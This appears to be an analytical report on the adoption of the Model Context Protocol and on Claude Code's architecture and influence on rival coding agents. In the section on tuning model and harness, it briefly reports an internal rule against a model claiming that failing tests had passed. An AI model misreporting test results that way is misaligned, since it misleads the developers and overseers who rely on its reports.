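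The range applies to the common standard, but most of what agents did with tools did not depend on one. Without MCP, any developer could have declared a weather function and written the code behind it. People wrote programs that convert OpenAPI descriptions into MCP servers very early on, so a developer without MCP could presumably have converted the same descriptions into function calls. Large companies would have paid for the connectors they needed, as they did before. The delay would have mostly affected small services and hobbyists, such as whoever wrote the unofficial calendar server of December 2024, because no AI company had much reason to build connectors for them.

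## How competitors adopted the protocol, and what the usage figures measure

By April 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supported the protocol, but that support was still limited. Programmers could build agents on OpenAI's models that used MCP servers, but ChatGPT users could not connect one. OpenAI took more than a year to bring full support to ChatGPT, first letting connected tools read information and later letting them make changes.

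### From developer kits to ChatGPT

Anthropic's launch announcement named two companies that had already connected their systems to the protocol, Block and Apollo, and four makers of programming tools that were working on doing the same: Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph. None of them was a major rival in language models.

Programmers adopted the protocol before competitors did. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, counted 33,319 GitHub projects that involve MCP, excluding those with little sign of activity. People created 1,163 of them in February 2025, 1,860 in March and 2,144 in April. The increase had already begun when OpenAI announced its support on 26 March.

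OpenAI at first let developers connect MCP servers only to its Agents SDK, an open-source toolkit for building agents, according to a company post that Willison (2025) reproduced. It was still working on support in ChatGPT's desktop app and in its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the move notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded start-up rival. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, already counted Microsoft as a supporter of MCP. It thought other companies would probably have to adopt the protocol or create competing standards, and left open what the big cloud providers would do.

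OpenAI next added support for remote servers to its API, on 21 May. Its *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) includes an example in which a few lines of code connect GPT-4.1 to a skincare shop's server. The user types "Add the Blemish Toner Pads to my cart", and the model does so and offers a checkout link. Developers could therefore use remote tools that take actions from that day. OpenAI also joined the protocol's steering committee.

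By December 2025, the other large companies also supported MCP. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, among the products that had adopted it. It lists Amazon only as a cloud provider that, like Google and Microsoft, helps customers run MCP servers. The list gives no adoption dates and does not distinguish products that could only read data through MCP from those that could also take actions.

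ChatGPT shows why that separation matters. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, servers no longer have to offer search and fetch tools, a requirement that suited a chatbot looking things up. In September 2025 OpenAI released a test version of "developer mode", which The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT* described as giving Plus and Pro subscribers on the web read and write access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" and warns that a model's mistakes could destroy data and malicious servers could steal it.

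Companies waited longer for full support. By June 2026, Tade95, a customer with a business account, had complained on OpenAI's forum (*Write actions blocked on custom MCP server*) that ChatGPT would not run tools that made changes. A reply said OpenAI was still rolling out full support. According to OpenAI's current help page, business, enterprise and education customers have it, while individual Pro subscribers can only read data. But the developer documentation still lists Pro and Plus accounts as eligible for both reading and writing.

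Developers could already use tools that take actions through the API in May 2025, so the technology was not the reason for the wait. OpenAI probably wanted safeguards first. ChatGPT can now ask for confirmation before making a change and block an especially risky one. It also keeps a saved copy of each approved server's tool list, so tools the server's owner adds later stay unavailable until an administrator accepts them. The protocol made connections easier to build, but each company still decided when its customers could use them and for what.

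### What the large numbers count

Anthropic reported two figures in December 2025: more than 10,000 active public servers, and more than 97 million downloads a month of the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code for sending and receiving its messages. The Japanese technology site ITmedia gave larger ones for 2026 in its report on a talk by David Soria Parra, the protocol's co-creator, though it did not say that they came from him. In September the Agentic AI Foundation added a growth rate for ChatGPT. These figures count different things:

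| Source and date | Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Over 10,000 active public servers | Servers open to the public, with "active" undefined | Companies' private servers, and how much anyone uses each server |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Over 97 million a month | Downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs | Software written without those SDKs |
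| ITmedia, 2026 | Over 500 million a month | SDK downloads, languages not stated | Software written without an SDK |
| ITmedia, first quarter of 2026 | Over 1.2 billion a month | Tool calls that Claude made through MCP | Every other company's models |
| Agentic AI Foundation, August 2026 | 98 times the January level | Tool calls by ChatGPT users | The number of calls in either month |
| Stein, February 2026 | 14 million a month | Installations of server packages from two public code libraries | Servers that companies host, and use after installation |

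Downloads of an SDK are the weakest evidence of use. Automated systems download the code again whenever they rebuild a program, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads, while a finished project that is no longer being rebuilt can add none. Part of the apparent fivefold rise from 97 million to 500 million may also be due to the later figure covering more programming languages.

Claude's 1.2 billion calls a month come closest to measuring what agents do, but one task can take several calls. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting. The model may check the calendar, search Slack, look for related emails and read documents in Google Drive, which is at least four calls for one request. At that rate, 1.2 billion calls would be about 300 million requests. A better model might make fewer calls for the same job, or more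 calls because it takes on longer jobs.

ChatGPT's 98-fold rise from January to August doesn't show how many calls its users made. A million calls in January would mean 98 million in August, less than a tenth of Claude's monthly total early in the year, while 20 million in January would mean nearly two billion in August. During those months, OpenAI was also widening access to tools that take actions. A customer who gains access goes from making no such calls to making some, so part of the rise must reflect wider access rather than growing demand.

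The foundation published the figure in an article about the protocol's July redesign, but the redesign does not appear to account for the growth. If the 98-fold rise had been spread evenly over seven months, calls would have nearly doubled every month. In August, the month after the redesign, they slightly more than doubled. The foundation also says the surge was already under way when the new version appeared. Two smaller companies reported jumps over the same weeks: Resend, which sends email for developers, passed a million MCP calls a month, and Railway, a hosting company, said its daily MCP users had grown by more than 500%. Neither company's figures separate the effect of the redesign from other changes that summer.

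### Stein's census of tools

Stein measured in much more detail what people connect to agents. The study began with GitHub projects that had at least one star (a user's bookmark) and the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, documentation or tags. Stein added entries from Smithery, a large public registry, and checked the result against two well-known lists of servers. There were 73,338 candidates. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to remove projects that were not servers, and dropped those that did not clearly describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, about nine each.

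The same model then sorted every tool into perception, reasoning or action, and matched it to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. To check the sorting, Stein asked fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning to label 100 items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on perception, reasoning or action. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.7. They agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3, on whether a server was narrow, like one that reads a single company's data, or general-purpose, like one that controls a web browser.

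Random errors of this size are more likely to hide a trend than create one, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the rise in action tools from 27% to 65% of usage. The exact shares could still be off by several percentage points. The rise was steeper among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. A shorter web version of the study by Stein gives the overall starting share as 24%, but this difference is small compared with a rise of about forty points.

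Much of the rise came from tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads were of tools that can take actions. An agent with a calendar tool can do only what the tool's author allowed, while one with a browser can press any button its user could, including on websites whose owners never intended an agent to visit.

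Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business and finance had 18% of the tools and only about 5% of downloads, but the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Soria Parra's talk, as ITmedia reported it, suggests why software leads. When Anthropic published the protocol, models could not work for long on their own, and developers could use it to build little more than demonstrations. Coding agents became the first real use because the model could keep correcting its work with tests and compilers, the programs that turn source code into working software. Accounting has fewer such automatic checks, so it had to wait for better models.

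### Why a download is not a call

Stein could estimate usage for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. People install these from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python code. A download shows only that a computer fetched the server. Stein could not tell which tools people used, so the study counted each download as one use of every tool on the server.

An email server might have one tool for reading messages and three for sending, deleting and labelling them. A thousand downloads would add 1,000 uses to the perception count and 3,000 to the action count, even if everyone who installed it only read mail. The 65% is best understood as the share of installed tools that could change something, weighted by number of installs. That is still useful to know, because an attacker who takes over an agent can use tools that its owner never uses.

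Downloads also count some of the protocol's use twice and miss much of it. A coding agent that starts work on a fresh virtual machine may download the same server again, while a server that a company hosts remotely adds no downloads however often people call it. The count therefore leaves out Claude's ready-made connectors and nearly everything in ChatGPT, which connects to remote servers and can reach a server on a user's own machine only through a special tunnel. So Stein's data describe developers better than office workers, and the data end before most of ChatGPT's growth in 2026.

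Smithery's data provide a partial check on the download figures, because Smithery counts uses and includes remote servers. Between January and August 2025, IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads in the main sample.

### The applications that make the calls

An MCP server responds only when an application calls it. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 of these applications in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They searched GitHub in 46 ways, discarded projects with fewer than ten stars, and used an OpenAI model to identify those that connect to MCP servers. They worked through 50 by hand to decide what to look for, then had a model read the code of the rest. In a further sample of 30, the model's answers matched theirs 96.5% of the time.

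They found that 81.1% of the applications use an official SDK and the others contain their own code for the protocol's messages, so SDK download counts miss almost a fifth of the applications in this sample. Most applications seem to have kept to the protocol's common core, but there was little agreement outside it. The applications did not even share a name for the file that lists their servers. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of the applications that used such a file.

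Human approval varied most. The protocol leaves it to the application, and only 37.2% of applications had code that blocks a tool call until the user allows it. ChatMCP, for instance, shows a dialog box that the user must answer, while NextChat logs the call and runs it. Most applications (77.2%) let the user turn servers or tools on and off in advance, and the model can then use whatever is on. A fifth of applications had neither control.

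The 37.2% figure probably overstates how often a person approves a call, since some of these applications stop asking once the user chooses "always". But the sample includes only open-source projects, so it leaves out closed products such as ChatGPT, and it gives a little-known chatbot the same weight as a popular one. Together with Stein's figures, the result suggests that many people can install tools that take actions into applications that never ask for approval, though neither study measured how many people do.

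### Servers that agents write

Stein found signs of help from an AI coding agent in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. Claude Code accounted for 69% of all servers with such signs, Cursor and GitHub Copilot for about 9% each, and OpenAI's tools for 6%.

Stein looked for traces of coding agents in each project's first month, such as a line crediting an agent as co-author or a settings file that only an agent uses. One trace was enough for a project to count, so the total can include projects in which a person wrote nearly all the code. Agents also leave no trace in many projects, and Stein thinks the count is too low overall. The 69% is less certain than the overall rise, because agents that sign their work are easier to find.

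Help from coding agents may explain some of the protocol's second surge. Chidambaram and colleagues found that the number of new MCP projects levelled off at between 1,190 and 1,800 a month after April 2025, even as OpenAI widened its support. It then climbed from 1,918 in January 2026 to 4,026 in March, and projects from the first half of 2026 make up 49.5% of their collection. They note that the climb followed Anthropic's transfer of the protocol to the foundation, but do not claim that the transfer caused it. By then, coding agents had made servers much easier to write, and the surge came just as most new servers began to show signs of agents' help. If agents caused the surge, the extra projects reflect easier production more than stronger demand.

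The number of repositories can be a poor measure of demand. Projects dealing with compliance under the EU's AI Act went from 3 before January 2026 to 307 after it, but the words that best distinguish the group include "meok" and "labs", which suggests that a single maker produced many of them. The fall in new projects after March is also an unreliable guide to demand, because Chidambaram and colleagues collected their data in June, before recent projects had time to attract stars or contributors.

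Researchers responded to the protocol's spread at about the same pace as programmers. The 802 publications in the study began to multiply in April 2025 and also peaked in March 2026. Researchers were more likely to study the protocol's weaknesses, with 12.9% of the publications dealing mainly with the security or privacy of MCP itself, compared with 1.4% of the GitHub projects. In 93.7% of the projects, MCP was a means to something else, such as reading email or querying a database.

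Many of these servers connect to services that software had been able to use for years. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an earlier study of 116 servers that companies published for their own products. It found that 89% of the servers relied at least partly on an existing web interface, and that 92% of the tools did little more than pass requests to it. The typical server offered only 19% of the available operations.

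## How Claude Code works

Claude Code, which helped write many of these MCP servers, began as a terminal program that Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic now also offers the same loop in a desktop app, in code editors, on the web, in Slack and in the automated pipelines that companies use to test and release software.

The set of tools has grown too. *Claude Code Tools* (2025) lists 18 that the model could call on 9 December 2025, and Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 in source code from March 2026. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because source code can include tools that appear only in certain settings. The 2025 list already had the tools needed to read, search and edit files and run commands. The later list in Anthropic's *Tools reference* adds tools for scheduling future work, watching background processes, publishing web pages and finding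 other agents to message. Most of these let Claude Code work longer or with less supervision, and have little to do with how it edits code.

Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source code. Barbaste and colleagues worked from a snapshot that had circulated outside the company, and they warn that version 2.1.206, on sale in July 2026, may differ from it. By 12 November the version number had reached 2.1.322, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026). Anthropic had added 41 pages to its documentation since August and removed 29. The documentation is therefore a better guide than the snapshot to how any one part behaves now, though the snapshot is still good evidence of how the program fits together.

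### The loop and its stopping conditions

The basic agent loop is simple. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small research agent whose loop takes 18 lines of code. Claude Code's loop does more. Among other things, it runs several read-only tools at once but keeps edits and commands in sequence. A user can also press Escape to stop it, or type a correction that the model reads as soon as its current tool calls finish.

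Normally the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. It can also end because of a limit on turns or spending, an error, or a refusal by the model. A normal ending doesn't guarantee that the job is finished, because the model may stop too early. To guard against this, Hermes, an open-source harness, rejects a final answer if the agent hasn't tested its latest code changes. Claude Code users can add a similar check with a script that runs whenever the agent is about to finish.

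A loop can also fail by never ending. Barbaste and colleagues found no automatic check for this in the Claude Code snapshot. OpenHands, another open-source harness, looks for five patterns of repetition, and Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls. In Claude Code, the user has to notice the problem or set a limit beforehand. An unattended run with no limit could repeat the same failing command for a long time at the user's expense.

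### Reading, editing and running commands

The reading tool returns a file with line numbers. If the file is too long, the model gets the first part with a notice explaining how to read the rest. The editing tool takes a piece of existing text and its replacement. The existing text must match the file exactly, down to the spaces, and appear only once unless the model asks to replace every copy. If a program contains the same line in two functions, an edit to one of them fails unless the model quotes enough of the surrounding code to identify it. Failed edits require extra calls, but they are much easier to notice than a change in the wrong place.

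Valente's agent sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, so he added a standing instruction to read them first. Anthropic built a similar rule into Claude Code's editing tool, which can refuse the edit. The difference between an instruction and a rule in the tool matters because instructions can describe checks that don't exist. The instructions for the model in OpenCode, an open-source rival, state that the editing tool will reject changes to unread files, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that does so.

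Bash, the tool for running commands, is the most powerful tool and the least predictable. It runs each command in a separate process, so an environment variable set in one command is gone by the next. If the model sets a test database's address in one call and starts the tests in another, the tests will fail for no obvious reason. A command can run for two minutes by default, or up to ten if the model sets a longer limit, and then usually continues in the background. Claude Code also limits how much output it passes to the model, which saves space in the model's context but can hide a useful line in a long log.

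Before each edit, Claude Code saves a copy of the file so that the user can undo the change. It can't undo actions outside those files, such as deleting a database or sending a message.

### Searching by text

The model finds code by searching for words. On Macs and Linux machines it now runs the standard commands `find` and `grep` through Bash, although the December 2025 list still had separate search tools. The main alternative is an embedding index, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that a program can retrieve passages with similar meanings even when they share no words. Barbaste and colleagues found no such index for code in any of the eleven harnesses they studied.

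Text search needs no preparation and always covers the current files, whereas a harness would have to update an index as the agent edits. But it finds only matching text, so a search for "login" will miss a function named `authenticate`, and the model may need several guesses to find it. Text search works better when the model knows the names programmers usually choose, and worse when a project uses many of its own abbreviations.

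A user can also install a language server, the kind of program that inspired MCP's design. It finds a function's exact definition and every place that uses the function, and it reports certain errors after each edit. It works only after the user installs a plugin for the programming language, and it is unavailable in sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud.

### Instructions, memory and compaction

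CLAUDE.md is a text file where a team records information the model needs in every session, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Claude Code can instead read AGENTS.md, the equivalent file for other agents. The model also keeps its own notes between sessions, and Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever is less.

The model usually follows these files, but nothing forces it to. Soldani considers misunderstanding this the most common cause of losing control of an agent. For example, a line in CLAUDE.md against pushing code to the main branch is only advice, but Claude Code will refuse the command if a permission rule blocks it.

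Everything the model reads takes up space in its context window, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the word fragments that models process. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates compaction shrinking a session from about 22,000 tokens to 9,000. The simulation assumes the summary is 12% as long as the text it replaces, so a real session could shrink by a very different amount.

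The summary loses details, and instructions from early in the conversation may disappear, including a casual "don't touch the payment code". Claude Code reloads CLAUDE.md and up to five recently changed files, but Anthropic warns that rules tied to particular folders are lost until the model works with matching files again. If one huge file refills the context window after every summary, Claude Code stops summarizing after a few attempts and shows an error.

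### Subagents

A subagent is a second loop with its own context window. The main model gives it a task and receives only its final answer, which keeps the main conversation short. In Anthropic's simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token answer. The work uses more tokens overall because the subagent also loads its own instructions and tools, which bring its total to nearly 10,000 in the simulation.

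The main model can't see how a subagent reached its answer, so it may confidently repeat the subagent's mistake. An ordinary subagent also starts without the conversation, and its task description may leave out something important. Anthropic offers a variant that avoids this problem by inheriting the whole conversation, but Soldani points out that this makes it a poor independent reviewer. He also reports that Claude Code can now delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run. Anthropic also has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which separate sessions share a task list and message one another directly.

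### Hooks, skills, plugins and MCP servers

Hooks are one of the four main ways users can extend Claude Code. A hook runs a user's script at a fixed point in the loop, whatever the model decides. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, while one that runs afterwards can only react. Hooks can fail silently. A script that watches for the old Grep tool will miss searches that the model now makes through Bash, and if a hook prints an ordinary message after an edit, the message goes to a log that the model never reads.

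A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular job, such as preparing a release. The model normally sees only a one-line description until it uses the skill, so a user can install dozens without using much of the model's context. But a vague description may lead the model to overlook a skill, and after compaction Claude Code may cut off the end of a long skill.

Users can also connect MCP servers. To save space, Claude Code now gives the model only the names of the servers' tools and lets it look up the full description of any it needs. With models and platforms that don't support this, every request includes every tool's full description.

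Plugins package these extensions for sharing, and installing one means trusting its author's software. Soldani notes that a plugin can add programs to the user's command line, start background processes and replace the main session's standing instructions. Since October 2026, plugins have also been able to include mods, code that runs inside Claude Code and can intercept any tool call.

### One bug, from request to commit

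Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix issue 412, which reports that login fails when the password contains a space. The model looks up the issue tracker's MCP tool and fetches the report. It searches for the code that handles passwords, reads ten files, and sends a subagent to find out how sessions work elsewhere in the project. It concludes that the web form turns the space into a plus sign and the server never turns it back. It then edits the code and adds a test, and a hook reformats the code after each change. Some tests fail, so the model alternates between editing and testing.

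When all the tests pass, the user types the name of a commit skill. The model checks the changes and commits them, which records them in the project's history. By default, the commit includes a line crediting Claude as co-author. In the snapshot, Claude Code's standing instructions forbid the model to commit unless the user asks.

The table estimates how the conversation grows over 40 tool calls. The sizes are averages from Anthropic's simulation: 1,725 tokens for a file, 600 for a search, 500 for an edit plus 110 for its hook, 1,200 for a test run and 180 for a git command. The number of calls of each kind and the 500 tokens for finding and fetching the issue are assumptions.

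| Step | Part at work | Tool calls | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | Standing instructions, CLAUDE.md, memory, names of skills and tools | 0 | 7,850 | 7,850 |
| Request and bug report | Tool search, MCP server | 2 | 545 | 8,395 |
| Finding the code | Bash with `grep` | 6 | 3,600 | 11,995 |
| Reading files | Reading tool, folder rules | 10 | 17,920 | 29,915 |
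| Background research | Subagent | 1 | 500 | 30,415 |
| Diagnosis and edits | Editing tool, formatting hook | 8 | 5,680 | 36,095 |
| Testing | Bash | 8 | 9,600 | 45,695 |
| Commit and summary | Commit skill, Bash with `git` | 5 | 1,920 | 47,615 |

The total is about a quarter of the 200,000-token window in Anthropic's simulation and about 5% of the million tokens that many current models allow, so this job would not normally trigger compaction. The total depends most on file size, and would be about 110,000 tokens if the ten files averaged 8,000 each. The starting figure may also be too low, since the simulation doesn't list the descriptions of the built-in tools separately.

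However, the model processes far more than 48,000 tokens, because it keeps nothing between requests and the harness has to resend the whole conversation after every tool result. If each tool call needs its own request, the 41 requests total roughly 1.2 million tokens. Prompt caching makes this affordable. The company running the model stores the computation for the unchanged beginning of the text and charges less to reuse it.

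### Tuning the model and the harness together

As its models improve, Anthropic removes or relaxes parts of the harness that made up for weaknesses in earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models must read a file before editing it, but newer models can often skip this step. Claude Code also used to give every model a to-do list to keep track of long jobs. The newest models no longer get one by default because, according to Anthropic, they can keep track without it and the list takes up space.

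Outside developers can adapt a harness to a model too. Hermes sends extra instructions on tool use to models from OpenAI, Google and others, but not to Claude, and its developers explain in the code which failures prompted these instructions. Aider, an independent harness, has 13 edit formats and chooses one to suit the model.

Outside developers can't change Claude itself. If Claude kept making mistakes with the editing tool, Anthropic could redesign the tool or train the next model to use it better, while Aider's developers could only try another format. In the Lingma SWE-GPT project, other researchers have already trained a model together with a software engineering process. Readers can't tell from the harness's source code how much Anthropic trains Claude this way, because the effects of training are in the model.

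Anthropic can presumably also try a new model in Claude Code before anyone outside has access to it. The snapshot does show the company testing instructions on its own staff. Barbaste and colleagues found that strict word limits and a rule against claiming that failing tests had passed were active only in versions for Anthropic's employees.

Claude Code puts its unchanging instructions first so that Anthropic's servers can reuse the same stored text across sessions. Hermes, OpenCode and Pi, another independent harness, also arrange their prompts for caching, so this technique isn't limited to companies that own both parts. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the vendor's unique advantage is its control over updates. Their best example is OpenAI, which can change Codex's instructions for each new model from its own servers, without users installing anything. They give no comparable example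 for Claude Code.

Anthropic also controls the price. A Claude subscription covers Claude Code, and Pi, another harness, copies Claude Code's opening instructions and the capitalization of its tool names so that it can use the same subscription. A harness billed per token may cost users more for the same work, however well designed it is.

Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much joint design improves the results, because that would require a version of Claude trained without regard to Claude Code. Some evidence suggests that much of a good harness is not specific to one model. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lin and colleagues improved a harness automatically, and the improved version also worked with other companies' models.

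## How Claude Code's design reached rival coding agents

Programmers had been using coding agents for more than a year when Anthropic released Claude Code, so some of the features it shares with rivals are older than it is. Others began in Claude Code and spread, and only those can be evidence that Anthropic sped up its competitors.

### Coding agents before Claude Code

The closest ancestor is Aider, the open-source harness with 13 edit formats. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, dates its GitHub repository to 9 May 2023. According to an early Aider README, a user started the program in a terminal, named the files to work on and typed a request. Aider sent those files to GPT-4, applied the model's edits and committed each change to the project's history, so the user could undo it. It also sent a map of the whole project, and the model could ask to see other files, but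 the user still chose the files and ran the tests.

That division of work suited the models of 2023. GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens, and fixing issue 412 in the worked example took nearly 48,000, so a model free to open ten files would have exceeded its token limit.

Aider's developers automated more as models improved. In May 2024, according to its release notes, Aider began checking the code after every edit and sending any errors back to the model. It could do the same with failing tests. That summer its developers let users name a conventions file to load in every session, much as Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md. Aider was also already adding its name to the author field of its commits.

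Other tools let the model choose its own steps. In SWE-agent, which Princeton researchers released in spring 2024, a model worked through a GitHub bug report by itself, using commands the researchers had designed for it. Devin, which the start-up Cognition announced in March 2024, had its own terminal, editor and web browser on a remote machine. Cline, an extension for Visual Studio Code from mid-2024, ran the loop on the programmer's computer and asked for approval before each edit or command. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, gained an agent in November 2024. GitHub previewed an agent mode for its Copilot assistant in February 2025, less than three weeks before Claude Code appeared.

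Claude Code was less distinct from its rivals than press coverage suggested. The American Bazaar repeated Anthropic's description of a collaborator that could search code, edit files, run tests and push work to GitHub, and wrote that this set it apart from tools like Cursor, whose agent could already do most of that. On launch day, Willison (2025) picked out the combination of a terminal chat with a model that could change code and run the tests itself. Aider already offered chat in the terminal, and Cline and Cursor already let a model change code and run tests in a self-directed loop. Claude Code combined the two, and it came from the company that trained the model.

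Rivals could already pay to use Claude. In mid-2024 Aider's developers made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the default for anyone with an Anthropic key, and called it the first model able to write such large, coherent and useful edits. Cursor also used Anthropic's models. Without Claude Code, many of its early users would have used Claude through another company's harness.

### The tools that followed

OpenAI released its own terminal agent, Codex CLI, in April 2025, two months after Claude Code's preview. Google followed with Gemini CLI in June. The order suggests a response to Claude Code, but with a gap of only two months, OpenAI may have started first. A basic agent takes little code. Valente's entire research agent has 1,471 lines and solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks.

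By mid-2026 nearly every large AI company had a terminal agent. Barbaste and colleagues list GitHub's Copilot CLI, which became generally available in February 2026, and Grok Build, which xAI released in May. They found more than two dozen active harnesses besides the eleven they studied. Some of these are based on Claude Code's rivals. Alibaba, for example, adapted Qwen Code from Gemini CLI, whose licence allows this.

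### Signs of copying in the source code

The best evidence of copying comes from comparing versions of the same harness. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight harnesses in April 2026 and again in July, when they added three more. They concluded that convergence had turned into imitation over those three months.

Their strongest example is Codex. OpenAI gave nine of its hooks the names that Anthropic uses, including PreToolUse, UserPromptSubmit and SubagentStop. Two teams that invented hooks independently would be unlikely to choose the same nine names. OpenAI also added its own hook, PostCompact, which runs after the harness summarizes a long conversation.

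Codex's importer finds Claude Code's session files on a user's computer, converts them into Codex's format and records what it has imported. It also offers to translate the user's Claude Code settings. The importer is better evidence of competition for users than of borrowed design, because OpenAI only had to understand Claude Code's file formats to build it.

The developers of OpenHands went further, building a harness that accepts plugins in Claude Code's format and a tool for delegating work that takes almost the same arguments as Claude Code's. OpenCode searches the folder where Claude Code keeps a user's skills, so a skill installed for Claude Code also works in OpenCode. The researchers added OpenCode only in July, so their comparison cannot show when this began.

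Some programmers copied the whole architecture. After Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, volunteers wrote Claw Code, which they describe as a clean-room reimplementation in Python and Rust. It reached about 100,000 GitHub stars within days, though stars measure curiosity better than use. Developers didn't need the leak to copy Claude Code's hook names or plugin formats, because Anthropic documents them for its users.

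The study is much better at detecting what other harnesses copied from Claude Code than what Claude Code copied from them. It had two versions of each of the other seven original harnesses but only one of Claude Code, from March 2026. If Anthropic borrowed from Codex that spring, the researchers would have missed it.

The researchers also found mistakes in their own April edition. They had reported that OpenAI wrote Codex's command rules in one configuration language when it had always used another, and they had overlooked a memory feature in OpenClaw, an assistant that works through messaging apps. A feature that seems new in July may therefore be older. They also used Claude to analyse the source code and draft the paper, running it in Claude Code, the tool at the centre of the comparison. They say they checked the findings against the code.

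### What the adoption counts show

Skills spread fastest. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard in December. In April 2026, six of eight harnesses supported skills and six supported the Model Context Protocol. By July, nine of the eleven harnesses supported skills and eight supported the protocol.

Among the original eight harnesses, neither the number supporting skills nor the number supporting MCP changed. The change came from the three newcomers, all of which support skills and two of which support MCP. The exception is Pi, whose developers reject MCP and tell users to write command-line programs with instructions for the model. The figures show that skills became common within six months of their release, but they are poor evidence that developers were turning away from MCP, since one project accounts for the gap.

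In April, Barbaste and colleagues described hooks as distinctive of Claude Code. By July, nine of the eleven harnesses had hooks or something similar, including six of the original eight. These features vary a good deal. Mistral Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, runs scripts before and after a tool call, as Claude Code does, whereas in Pi almost everything is an extension that responds to events.

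The same check weakens some of the study's other evidence that features spread. The study's count of harnesses with checkpoints, which let a user restore earlier versions of files, rose from one to three. Both additions, Hermes and OpenCode, were new to the sample, so no harness in the original group gained the feature. The rise in read-only planning modes is better evidence, because all four of the model companies' harnesses were in the sample in April. Two of them had such a mode then, and all four had one by July.

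### Independent invention and rivals' own leads

Barbaste and colleagues judged that most similarities in April came from developers finding the same solutions independently. All eleven harnesses use some version of the ReAct loop, which predates them. Most can also hand work to subagents, but in different ways. Claude Code's subagents can reuse the parent's stored prompt, which saves money. Codex keeps a tree of separate threads, and Mistral Vibe runs one subagent at a time.

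Different code could come from separate invention or from a team writing its own version of a rival's idea. So source code can almost never prove independence, though it can sometimes prove copying. Codex, like Claude Code, now lets the model look up some tool descriptions only when it needs them. The researchers list this among the patterns that spread, but elsewhere write that OpenAI arrived at it independently.

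Rivals were ahead of Claude Code in several areas. OpenAI built sandboxing into Codex for Linux, macOS and Windows, using the operating system to limit what commands can reach. Google also built a sandbox for all three systems. Claude Code's sandbox is optional. Codex also had the most automated long-term memory in the study, with a background agent that extracts facts from past sessions and merges them into files for future ones.

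Developers also borrowed from harnesses other than Claude Code. Comments in Hermes's code credit OpenCode for the way it matches text when editing, Codex for automatic approvals, OpenClaw for instructions to a coordinating agent, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, for hints about a project's folders.

### Anthropic's published advice

Rivals could also learn from four engineering articles on building agents that Anthropic published between December 2024 and September 2025. In them, the company advised developers to write their own loops instead of relying on general-purpose frameworks, offer a few well-designed tools, fetch information when the model needs it and use subagents for work that can run in parallel.

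The harnesses largely match this advice. None of the eleven runs its agent on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain, and none searches code with embeddings. Even Google's Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own frameworks. But Anthropic may have described what any competent team would discover. Barbaste and colleagues caution that agreement does not show influence, and say it would take interviews with each company's engineers to find out.

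Some details count against influence as the main explanation. Anthropic suggested that a mixture of methods could work and did not tell developers to avoid indexing code in advance, yet the harnesses use no such index. Anthropic also warned that most coding has less work that can be done in parallel than research does, yet at least seven of the harnesses have a main agent that delegates to others. The researchers think this delegation mostly serves exploration, which would fit the warning.

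Some of the advice Anthropic spread was also older than the articles. In *Building effective agents*, it urged developers to put as much effort into the interface between agent and computer as designers put into interfaces for people. Barbaste and colleagues trace that idea to the article in one passage, but in another they credit SWE-agent, a project by university researchers, with introducing the agent–computer interface months earlier.

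Valente's research agent is one documented case of influence. He started from the ReAct paper, then drew on an OpenAI article about Codex and an Anthropic article about Claude Code. He built the agent as a teaching tool rather than a competing product, and he had two companies' advice to choose from.

### How many months of lead

The table shows how far ahead of its rivals Claude Code was on five features. It gives a range where rivals appear in the study's snapshots but not in a dated release.

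| Feature | In Claude Code | In other harnesses | Claude Code's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that edits files and runs commands by itself | February 2025 | SWE-agent, Devin, Cline and Cursor in 2024 | None |
| Terminal agent from a major model company | February 2025 | Codex CLI in April 2025, Gemini CLI in June | Two to four months |
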